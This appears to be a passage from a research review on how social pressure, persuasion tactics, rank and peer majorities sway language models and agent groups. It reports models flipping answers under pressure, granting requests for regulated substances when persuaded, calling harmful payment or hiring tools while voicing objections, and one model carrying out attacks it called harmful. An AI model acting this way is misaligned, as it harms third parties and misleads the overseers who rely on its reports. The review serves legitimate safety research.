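The researchers then asked the question with only four of the options, suggested a new wrong option, and had the model choose between its first answer and the new one. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the seven models switched:

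| Questions | Always the same answer (H = 0) | Varying answers (H > 0) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 26.6 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 12.6 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 19.2 |

In almost every case, models were more likely to switch when they were uncertain. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where it switched on 7.0% of the questions it answered consistently and 77.2% of the others. Models also switched more readily when they found the suggested option plausible, and generally when the prompt attributed it to an expert.

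Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and conclude that the usual measures overstate it. In their averages, the overstatement is only 2 to 3 points, because the models answered most questions consistently.

The label is doubtful because zero entropy means only that the model gives the same answer every time, and that answer can be wrong. A model that always makes the same mistake on a medical question would count as certain. If it then changed its answer on a second look, it would count as sycophantic. This may partly explain why the rates at zero entropy are so much higher than the 3.5% flip rate in Yang and colleagues' study, which required the model to be right at least 80% of the time. Separating consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones would test this explanation.

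The main prompt also puts little social pressure on the model. The user says "Consider this alternative option" and asks the model to re-evaluate the question, but doesn't claim to believe the alternative. The model could reasonably infer that the user has a reason for offering a new option after seeing its answer, so switching might reflect an inference about the question rather than an attempt to please the user.

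### The user as source and as audience

Guo and colleagues liken pure sycophancy to normative influence, and switching driven by uncertainty to informational influence. Shapira and colleagues tested the normative explanation more directly. They gave four models questions that the models had answered correctly, added that the user believed a wrong option was correct, and said either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would.

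The user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by a similar amount whether or not the user would see the reply. This is evidence against the idea that models say one thing to please the user while holding to another answer. But the test may underestimate the role of approval, because both prompts told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which could have made the user's approval irrelevant even when the user would see the reply.

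Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy arises mostly because models give too much weight to unsupported claims in the prompt. A wrong answer from an apparently credible source changed the models' answers far more often than the same answer from the user. When the user and the source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Still, an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

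If this view is right, making a model less sycophantic could also make it worse at accepting corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted far fewer suggestions from credible sources. Prompts that warned models about sycophancy lowered the adoption rates for both users' suggestions and those from credible sources.

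The researchers found the same trade-off in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Out of billions of weights in each model, they set to zero the 1,000 that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and with new wordings, and their general abilities hardly changed. But they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. The intervention had no consistent effect on excessive praise or on validating users' personal views, which is further evidence that "sycophancy" covers several behaviours.

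### Separating evidence from pressure

In real conversations, evidence and insistence often arrive together. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) varied them separately in 36 scenarios. In one, a model judges whether a patient with a respiratory illness should receive antibiotics. The evidence is new signs of lung infection and a laboratory culture that grows harmful bacteria. The pressure is a message from the clinic director, who wants a prescription before the holiday closure.

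Each has its own control. In place of the new findings, the file mentions a provisional decision to prescribe that adds no medical information. In place of the demand, the director asks to receive the decision once the panel has recorded it. The four combinations allow the researchers to measure the effect of pressure both with and without the evidence:

pressure effect = ½ [(pressure only − neither) + (both − evidence only)]

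They calculated the evidence effect the same way. For verdicts and recommended actions, they compared replies in pairs and subtracted the share that moved against the evidence or pressure from the share that moved with it. The resulting score ranges from −1 to 1.

When Qwen3-8B gave a verdict (oppose, uncertain or support), evidence had an effect of 0.35 and pressure had an effect of 0.12. When it recommended an action, evidence had no clear effect (−0.04), while pressure had an effect of 0.18. So the model could look responsive to evidence or to pressure, depending on the form of the question. When someone pressured Llama3.1-8B, its probability estimates moved 8.6 points away from what that person wanted.

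The measured effect of pressure also depended on the control message. Guo and Cui tried another control in which the director asked the panel to record whatever decision the case materials supported. In the same test, the effect of pressure on Qwen's verdicts was 0.08 relative to the original control and −0.13 relative to this one. The sign reversed because the alternative message had itself changed the verdicts.

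Telling a model to ignore pressure can similarly appear to help while making its estimates move more. For Gemma3-12B, the instruction lowered the net effect of pressure on probability estimates by 9.0 points but raised the average size of the movement, regardless of direction, by 6.7 points, because some estimates now moved away from what the director or another stakeholder wanted. Adding an instruction to update on new evidence increased Gemma's response to evidence under pressure by 23.5 points, while the results for Qwen and Llama were too uncertain to show whether it helped. These instruction tests used only 12 scenarios with three samples per condition, and all three models are small.

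## From stated judgment to compliance and action

Most of the experiments so far measured how a model answers questions, such as whether a claim is true or how good an offer is. A deployed model also decides whether to grant requests, and an agent with tools can make a payment or delete a file. A social cue may change a model's stated judgment, its compliance with requests or its actions without changing the other two.

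One reason is that each outcome depends on different factors. A bank account's balance is the same whoever asks, but a bank should tell the account holder and not a stranger. A model can likewise be equally sure of a fact in two conversations and share it in only one. An agent's actions also depend on its tools and the steps it has already taken.

The outcomes can also have different thresholds. Suppose a code-reviewing agent describes a change as safe if it puts the probability of safety above 50%, but merges the change only if the probability is above 90%. If a colleague's reassurance raises the probability from 40% to 70%, the agent starts describing the change as safe but doesn't merge it. If the reassurance instead raises it from 85% to 95%, the agent merges a change it already described as safe. An experimenter who recorded only descriptions would miss this second effect.

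### Seven principles of influence

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups common ways of getting people to say yes under seven principles. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether these principles also make models grant requests that they should refuse. Cialdini was one of the researchers. The table describes each principle as it applies to people and gives the models' compliance rates without and with it:

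| Principle | Tendency in people | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deferring to experts and officials | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Acting consistently with what one has already agreed to | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Helping those one likes | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning favours | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Valuing what is rare or about to run out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Doing what comparable people do | 57% | 76% |
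| Unity | Favouring members of one's own group | 23% | 45% |

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning on, for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasion prompts. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19.

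Commitment and unity had the largest effects, and liking and reciprocity the smallest. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because the effects varied substantially with how they worded each principle. The control rates support the warning, since they range from 19% to 57% even though all the controls asked the same models about the same substances. Differences between the controls therefore changed compliance by up to 38 points, more than twice the average effect of the principles.

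Each principle was also tested with only one pair of prompts, so the evidence for each is weaker than the number of conversations suggests. The effects varied widely between models and substances too. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that the unity prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one substance, compared with an average rise of 22 points.

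The commitment result is hard to interpret because its control is less closely matched. In the published example, the model grants an easier request first in the treatment conversation, while the control conversation has no earlier exchange. The model may be staying consistent with its earlier reply, or it may be continuing a pattern of answering questions of that kind. The average effect of the other six principles is about 12 points.

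The researchers ran a pilot on many substances and chose from those for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the overall control rate of 35.3% does not estimate how often these models grant objectionable requests. This selection left room for compliance to rise or fall, but it also makes the effect look large in percentage points. A rise from 35.3% to 51.3% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.9. The same multiplier would raise a compliance rate of 1% only to about 1.9%.

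A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance, and its ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of two people. The categories are based on how much detail a reply contained, so even a reply rated as full compliance may contain incorrect details.

### The 2025 pilot

An earlier study found a much larger effect. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model without a reasoning mode, asking it to insult the user or to help make restricted substances. The seven principles together raised compliance by 39 points, from 33.4% to 72.1%, compared with 16 points in the 2026 study.

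The models, requests and prompts all changed between the two studies, so the difference in results may not be due to reasoning. Running the 2026 prompts on the same models with reasoning off would isolate its effect. Some models' written reasoning included remarks that identified a tactic, for example that the user was trying to flatter the model. Comparing compliance in conversations with and without such remarks would give a first indication of whether identifying a tactic makes a model less likely to comply.

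The order of the principles changed as well. For the insult requests in the pilot, scarcity raised compliance from 13% to 85%, the second-largest effect after commitment, but in 2026 it raised compliance by only 9 points. Social proof had the smallest effect in the pilot, where its control rate was already 90%, and the third largest in 2026. These changes support the warning about rankings.

### Why tactics mattered more for requests than for facts

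When Yang and colleagues pushed models towards particular answers, adding a fallacy or an emotional appeal to plain insistence made the models, on average, slightly less likely to give in. In other work, however, Cialdini's principles clearly affected compliance. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

Social information is more relevant to a request than to a fact. Paris is the capital of France whoever asks, so a claim of expertise or friendship gives a model no reason to change its answer. But many sensitive requests have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the identity of the person asking is some evidence of which use is likely. A model can sensibly take this into account even though it can't verify who is asking. This would explain the effect of authority better than the effect of liking, since praise for the model is very little evidence of what the user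 intends.

Another part of the explanation is that models rarely yielded on basic facts, so even a tactic that doubled the odds would have added little. But this can't fully explain the result, because the tactics also didn't help on average across the full benchmark, where adoption rates were well above zero.

The controls also differed. In the benchmark's plain condition, the user had already pushed the answer three times, so a tactic's effect was measured on top of that repetition. In most of the 2026 compliance prompts, the user asked once. A tactic may work in place of persistence but add nothing to it. To test these explanations, a researcher could apply the same tactics to questions and requests with similar control rates, asking once in some conversations and several times in others.

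### Bosses and subordinates

The rank of the person asking can affect both persuasion and compliance. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play pairs of characters such as a school principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous chef. In one experiment, one character tried to change the other's mind, and in another, one asked for something that a model should refuse. The request could come from either the superior or the subordinate. GPT-5 judged the results, shown here as percentages:

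| Model | Persuaded by subordinate | Persuaded by superior | Complied with subordinate | Complied with superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

Superiors were more persuasive and obtained more compliance in all six models, but their advantage in persuasion was not largest in the same models as their advantage in compliance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage was one of the largest for persuasion but the smallest for compliance. The rank correlation between the two advantages across models is only about 0.09. With so few models and such small advantages, the weak correlation could be noise, but it gives no support to using one outcome as a substitute for the other.

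Swapping the ranks of teacher and principal changes who responds as well as who asks. The principal might refuse more often because a principal is responsible for the school, even if the asker's rank made no difference. Adding conversations between two teachers and between two principals would separate these effects. As with the named ballot, a model may also be predicting what a teacher in such a story would do.

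The compliance gaps of 2.0 to 3.7 points are small compared with the judge's errors, because people disagreed with its verdicts in roughly a fifth of the conversations they checked. Errors equally common for both ranks would shrink the gap rather than create one, but the judge could also score the same reply differently depending on who receives it.

Vijjini and colleagues conclude that rank affects compliance less in larger models, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the main results, the gap for Llama 3.1 is 2.0 points with 8 billion parameters and 2.1 with 70 billion, and GPT-4.1 has the largest gap. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the gap for the larger Llama is only 1.1 points.

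An instruction not to show the effect cut GPT-5's gap in compliance between superiors and subordinates from 2.2 percentage points to 0.1, but it did so by nearly eliminating compliance altogether. The rates fell to 0.2% for subordinates and 0.3% for superiors, which is too low to tell whether the model still favoured superiors in relative terms.

Status can also matter less than ability. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the weaker of two models deferred in 78% of trials, whatever status the researchers gave it. The stronger model deferred in 37% of trials when it had the higher status. A weaker model may have good reason to defer to a stronger one, so its high rate of deference isn't necessarily a response to social pressure.

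### Stated beliefs and tool choices

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the researchers compared what models said with what they did. They asked a model whether it supported or opposed a statement and gave it a related task in which each available tool implied a position. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for example, implies support for veganism. The model then debated another model about safety questions and moral dilemmas, or read long political texts, and the researchers repeated both tests. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed:

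| Model | Statement after debate | Tool choice after debate | Statement after reading | Tool choice after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

After debates, GPT-5's statements changed more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4's, but the two models' tool choices changed equally often. Measuring only statements would have made Claude seem far harder to influence. Geng and colleagues suggest that Claude's statements changed less partly because its safety training led it to keep refusing the unsafe requests under debate.

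They conclude that changes in behaviour partly match changes in stated belief. The overall percentages can't establish this, because they don't show whether both changes occurred on the same questions. GPT-5's two rates after debate add up to 95.3%, which is less than 100%, so its statements could in principle have changed on one set of questions and its tool choices on another, with no overlap. Counting the questions on which both changed, only one changed, or neither changed would show how closely the two are linked.

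The percentages also include positions that would have changed if the researchers had just asked again, and tool choices may be less repeatable than statements. For example, after GPT-5 did online research on political topics, 1.7% of its statements and 9.9% of its tool choices had changed. The research may have influenced its tool choices more than its statements, or its tool choices may vary more whenever the test is repeated. Repeating both tests after neutral text of the same length would distinguish these possibilities.

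In a selection of the political texts, Geng and colleagues hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question. With the conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90.0% of cases whether or not those sentences were hidden. They infer that the overall framing of a text matters more than its specific information. This result makes a neutral-text control especially desirable, because it would show how much of the change depends on the text being political at all.

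Statements and actions also responded differently to the persuasion technique and the length of the conversation. The researchers had one model try to persuade another using relevant facts, social norms, shared values, empathy or the endorsement of prominent figures. In an analysis of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the technique had a significant effect on statements but no detectable effect on tool choices. GPT-5's statements changed between 60.8% and 72.7% of the time depending on the technique, and its tool choices between 40.0% and 43.9%. In tests with facts and empathy, statements shifted mostly in the early rounds, whereas tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test would therefore detect most of the change in these models' statements but underestimate the change in their actions.

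### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can also take actions that it judges harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which followed a security incident in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. This resembles the behaviour of the agents that followed malicious advice towards outcomes they rated as bad.

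The contradiction can occur even within one conversation. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 108 workplace requests that were clearly wrong, such as rejecting all female job candidates. Each model had 21 ordinary tools for tasks like filtering candidates, sending messages and making payments. The requests came in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, with no added pressure or one of five kinds. The system prompt was either an "ethical" one that told the model to refuse harmful requests or a neutral one that didn't. There were 194,400 trials in total.

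In one trial, a user asked Qwen3-14B to bribe an environmental inspector and record the payment as consulting. The model called the payment tool, edited the record, and then warned that bribery was prohibited and suggested legal alternatives. Someone who read only this advice might think that the model had objected before acting.

The models made 16,822 tool calls or sets of calls that could change something and contained meaningful details. A judge model assessed each one alongside the reply. It classified 8.57% as combining a harmful call with a refusal or an ethical objection, and 86.19% as complying with the request in both words and action.

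These figures leave out the roughly 177,000 trials in which the model called no tool, so 8.57% is not the share of all refusals that were false. If most of those trials ended in refusals, fewer than 1% of refusals came with a harmful call. These cases were also concentrated in a few models, with Llama-3.1-8B alone accounting for about 42%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 made no tool calls in response to the harmful requests. Lack of ability doesn't explain this for Gemini, at least, since it completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a separate test with the same tools.

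The exact size of the gap is uncertain. One of the researchers checked 83 Portuguese cases and agreed with only about two thirds of the judge's labels for this category, although the judge also missed some cases. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. The evidence is clearer that the objections did little to make the calls harmless. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of those with an objection and 74% of those without one changed something.

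The table gives the percentage of all trials in which a model took a harmful action, for each kind of pressure:

| Added pressure | Ethical system prompt | Neutral system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 12.27 |
| Others supposedly do the same | 1.74 | 10.68 |
| Urgency | 2.49 | 14.03 |
| An order from a superior | 3.04 | 14.76 |
| Earlier cooperation | 3.14 | 15.02 |
| Claimed prior approval | 3.79 | 15.10 |

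No kind of one-sentence pressure from a user raised the rate by more than 3 points. Removing the ethical instructions from the company's system prompt raised it by about 11 points on average.

Appeals to what others do made the models slightly less likely to act, whereas the social proof prompt in the 2026 compliance study raised compliance by 19 points. Bonás and colleagues suggest that models may recognise familiar manipulation, but they didn't test this. The content of the requests may also matter, since a question can seem legitimate when the model is told it is common in university courses, but the claim that other companies discriminate doesn't make discrimination acceptable.

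The language of the request greatly affected how some models acted. With the ethical system prompt, Llama-3.1-8B took a harmful action in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi ones. In one matched case, it refused a request in English to show only male candidates but applied the filter when the request was in Hindi. Across the 30 models, harmful actions were significantly more common in Hindi and Portuguese than in English with the ethical prompt, and in Hindi and Spanish with the neutral one. A model translated the scenarios from Portuguese without a systematic check by bilingual people, so some of the differences may come from the translations. Errors in translating into Portuguese can't explain the Portuguese result, because the scenarios were originally written in that language.

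## Opinion dynamics in groups of models

In most conformity experiments, the researcher writes the peers' answers in advance, so the model's reply can't affect them. In a group of interacting agents, the next agent reads each reply. A weak tendency to follow the majority can then build up until everyone agrees, but if the agents are erratic enough, majorities can keep breaking up. Mathematics from the physics of magnets can predict which will happen from how a single model responds to a majority.

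### One agent's response

Suppose N agents each hold one of two opinions. The balance of opinion is

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

where N₊ is the number of agents with the first opinion and N₋ the number with the second. It is 1 if everyone holds the first opinion, −1 if everyone holds the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m = (30 − 20) / 50 = 0.2.

When an agent sees the others' opinions and chooses again, the probability that it chooses the first opinion is roughly

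P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force, β (beta), measures how steeply the agent's choice follows the balance of opinion. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always joins the larger side. The agent's built-in bias towards the first opinion, h, has the same units as m, so an agent with h = 0.1 responds to an even split as an unbiased agent would to m = 0.1.

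With β = 1.5 and no bias, an agent facing the split of 30 to 20 joins the majority with probability ½ [1 + tanh(0.3)] ≈ 0.65.

### The Curie-Weiss model

The same formula describes the Curie-Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet as many tiny magnets that each point up or down. Each one tends to align with the average direction of the others, while heat flips them at random. At high temperatures the directions cancel out, but below a critical temperature most of them line up. For agents, β corresponds to the inverse of temperature and h to an external magnetic field.

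In the example, 60% of the group holds the first opinion, but an agent that chooses again picks it 65% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. Without a bias, it stops growing when

m = tanh(βm)

At β = 1.5 this happens at m ≈ 0.86, with 93% of the agents on one side. At β = 0.8, an agent facing a 60% majority would join it only 58% of the time, so the majority would shrink towards an even split. The boundary between the two outcomes is β = 1.

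Even above that boundary, a few agents may be choosing the minority opinion at any moment. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, count a group as coordinated only when every agent agrees at once. In a nearly unanimous group, an agent picks the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters on average. This number falls to one when

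β = ½ ln N

which is approximately the threshold that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia derive. Above it, ordinary chance soon removes the last dissenters. Below it, unanimity requires an unusual coincidence, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group.

These values follow from the formulas with h = 0:

| β | Chance of joining a majority of 30 in 50 | Share on the majority side once settled | Approximate size limit for unanimity, e^(2β) |
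|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58% | 50% | No lasting majority |
| 1.5 | 65% | 93% | 20 |
| 2 | 69% | 98% | 55 |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% | 400 |

Adding 1 to β multiplies the size of the largest group that can agree by about seven, so two models with fairly similar responses can have very different limits.

### Measuring the majority force

In work first posted in 2024, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families on a choice that gave an agent no reason to prefer either side. The prompt listed the agent's "friends" by random names, each followed by that friend's opinion, the letter k or z, and asked which opinion the agent wanted to support. The list left out the agent's own current opinion, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

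Models are often biased toward one label, so the researchers randomly swapped the meanings of the two letters. This worked for k and z but not for "yes" and "no", because the models' bias toward "yes" was too strong. The researchers then fitted β to the share of agents choosing the first opinion at each value of m.

The curve fitted every model well except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. This exception qualifies De Marzo's later comment, in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, that every tested model "obeys the same mathematical law".

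In simulated groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but didn't reach it in the time allowed, an average of ten choices per agent.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 changed the curves little. If the randomness came mostly from sampling, the higher temperature should have flattened them considerably. The randomness probably came more from the prompts, which had new random names each time. If so, P(m) is mainly the share of possible lists that lead the model to one answer, rather than the model's uncertainty about any particular list.

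Prompt wording also mattered for some models. With two of the five wordings, Llama 3 70B had a very different curve, which the formula didn't fit well. β therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

### Critical group size

For most models, β fell as the group size N grew, while the β needed for unanimity rises with N. The two are equal at the critical group size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

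Simulations of whole groups supported these estimates. The time that Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o took to agree rose steeply near their critical group sizes, while GPT-4 Turbo's grew slowly, as the Curie-Weiss model predicts for β = 3.75. The evidence is weakest for the largest groups, because GPT-4 Turbo was run only three times with 500 agents and once with 1,000.

In another experiment, the researchers started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and repeatedly split any group that failed to agree into its two camps. The splitting stopped once the groups were small enough to agree, and one subgroup of 25 agreed quickly.

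Critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Since this size grows exponentially with β, even a steady rise in β with capability could produce the pattern.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 personal relationships. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release on the work, calls 1,000 an AI equivalent. But the agents don't have to maintain relationships or find out what anyone thinks, because each prompt lists everyone's current opinion. People given the same list might also agree in much larger groups.

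### Reading a long list

A model might fail to follow a narrow majority in a long list because it can't tell which side is ahead. Itkin (2026) argues in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that this is why critical group sizes exist. Itkin fitted β for six models using the original prompt. The models easily followed a large majority (m = 0.5, or 75% of the group) at every group size, but some responded less reliably to small majorities as the list grew.

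Itkin then added the number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o's β no longer fell as the group grew, so it no longer had a critical size. Adding these numbers made no difference to DeepSeek-chat, whose β had been about 1.9 at every group size.

The two studies define critical size differently. Itkin asks when β falls to 1, the point at which a majority can't last, while De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia ask when the group can no longer become unanimous:

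| Model | Size at which unanimity fails | Size at which any majority fails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not tested | 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | Not tested | No limit |

A model with no limit in the last column can still have one in the other column. The formula β = ½ ln N gives DeepSeek-chat, with a β of 1.9, a limit of about 45 agents for unanimity. In a group of 1,000, about 97% of the agents would agree, and the rest would keep changing sides. An application may need no more agreement than that, in which case the smaller limits exaggerate the problem.

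De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had already rejected poor counting as an explanation. They showed the models up to 501 letters, with 40% to 60% of them k and the rest z, and asked which was more common. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow a majority even in groups of 20, but with 501 letters it was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (76%) or GPT-4 Turbo (75%). If the balance varied evenly over that range, an accuracy of 76% would correspond to a β of about 6.5, far above the 3.1 needed for unanimity among 500 agents.

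A bare string of letters may be easier to read than a list of names and opinions, so this control isn't conclusive. But Itkin also asked GPT-4o which opinion was more common, without asking it to choose one, and again found no decline with group size. Itkin takes this as support for the perceptual explanation, but it seems to be evidence against it, because GPT-4o could identify the majority in a long list when asked to.

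The results are consistent with each other if GPT-4o can find the majority but doesn't reliably do so when asked for its own opinion. Stating the totals would then help by making the majority hard to overlook. But Itkin didn't test an irrelevant sentence of the same length, so the effect could also come from adding any sentence to the prompt. Asking the model to count first and then choose would show whether it still departs from a majority it has identified.

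### Settling on the less favoured opinion

Models are unlikely to have much built-in preference between the letters k and z. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the work to 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, and added h to the formula. They tested nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

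A strong enough majority force can keep a group on the side that its members are biased against. Suppose β = 1.5 and h = 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the favoured opinion 57% of the time, so the group will usually settle on that side. But if more than about two thirds of the agents start on the other side, the majority force outweighs the bias, and the group tends to settle with about 88% of its members holding the opinion they are biased against.

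The opposing stable state exists only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 1.5 the limit is about 0.14. (If the bias stands outside the inner brackets, as in tanh(βm + h), the same limit is about 0.21.) A group with a stronger bias returns to the favoured opinion wherever it starts.

Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 70% started on biological sex classification (m = −0.4), some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, nearly all runs stayed there. For "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", Gemma always returned to renewable energy. Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification, so the outcome depends on both the model and the question.

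The fitted values of β and h implied that groups could remain on the less favoured side for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. To check this, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the less favoured side. The calculated limit correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed on that side from those where they returned to the favoured side.

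This check mostly tests whether two numbers can summarise an agent's response. The agents had no memory, and each saw only a shuffled list of randomly named agents. If the names and order carry no information, P(m) alone determines what the group does, so a forecast can fail only if the curve is a poor fit or was measured badly. The result doesn't show that the same formula would work for agents that argue with or remember one another.

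De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call these outcomes collective misalignment and conclude that aligning individual agents doesn't guarantee a safe group. But they count a group as misaligned whenever it holds the opposite opinion from the one it would reach after an even start, even if the choice is between pizza and pasta, one of the pairs they tested. They also estimated h from replies to lists of peers, so h may differ from the preference a model would express alone.

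The models answered with little or no reasoning. In the conformity experiments described earlier, reasoning roughly halved how often models adopted a wrong majority's answer. If reasoning also lowers β here, a group would be able to remain on the less favoured side for fewer opinion pairs.

### Tipping points

Agents that never change their opinion can push a group from one stable state to the other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added 35 stubborn supporters of biological sex classification to 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The group switched to that opinion and stayed there after the stubborn agents left. The group also shifted when 225 stubborn agents opposed renewable energy, but it returned to its earlier opinion after they left.

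The group's current opinions thus carry forward the effect of past pressure, even though its members have no memory. Physicists call this hysteresis. When the researchers gradually increased and then reduced the number of stubborn agents, the group switched at different points depending on whether the number was rising or falling. On average, these points were close to those calculated from β and h, although individual results varied.

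For an unbiased group of 50, the same calculation gives a tipping point of about 5 stubborn agents when β = 1.5 and about 16 when β = 3. A stronger majority force therefore makes it harder for a few agents to move a group from its current position, whether that position is right or wrong.

The researchers report that in some cases fewer than 10% stubborn agents are enough. The gender example needed many more, 35 out of 85. An attacker might need fewer separate agents, however, because agents respond to the opinions they see, and a few accounts that post often could look like a much larger group.

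### Does the majority force weaken in larger groups?

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues also measured β for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to weaken. This conflicts with the earlier finding that β falls as groups grow, even though three researchers worked on both studies. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, the version of the earlier study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, still reports the fall.

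The two conflicting results imply different risks. If β falls, large groups will have difficulty reaching agreement. If β holds steady while the bias weakens, large groups will become more likely to stay with an opinion that their members disfavour.

Newer models may be better at following long lists. This would fit Itkin's finding that β declined in GPT-4o and two other older models but not in Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. The studies also used different prompts: one described "friends" choosing between letters, and the other described AI agents choosing between meaningful opinions. Running both prompts on the same models would separate the two explanations.

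### Conventions in naming games

Another way to study group size is to keep each agent's prompt the same length however many agents there are. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, did this with a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each choose a name, usually a single letter, from the same list. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt shows only its last few interactions and doesn't mention a wider group.

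Agents are rewarded for matching their partners, so the game tests coordination rather than willingness to give up a correct answer. Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on a shared letter with all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama). Llama 3 groups of up to 200 also reached consensus, at about the same speed relative to their size. This is well above the limit of about 30 agents that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found for Llama 3 when the prompt listed every agent. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with long lists contributing to the lower limit.

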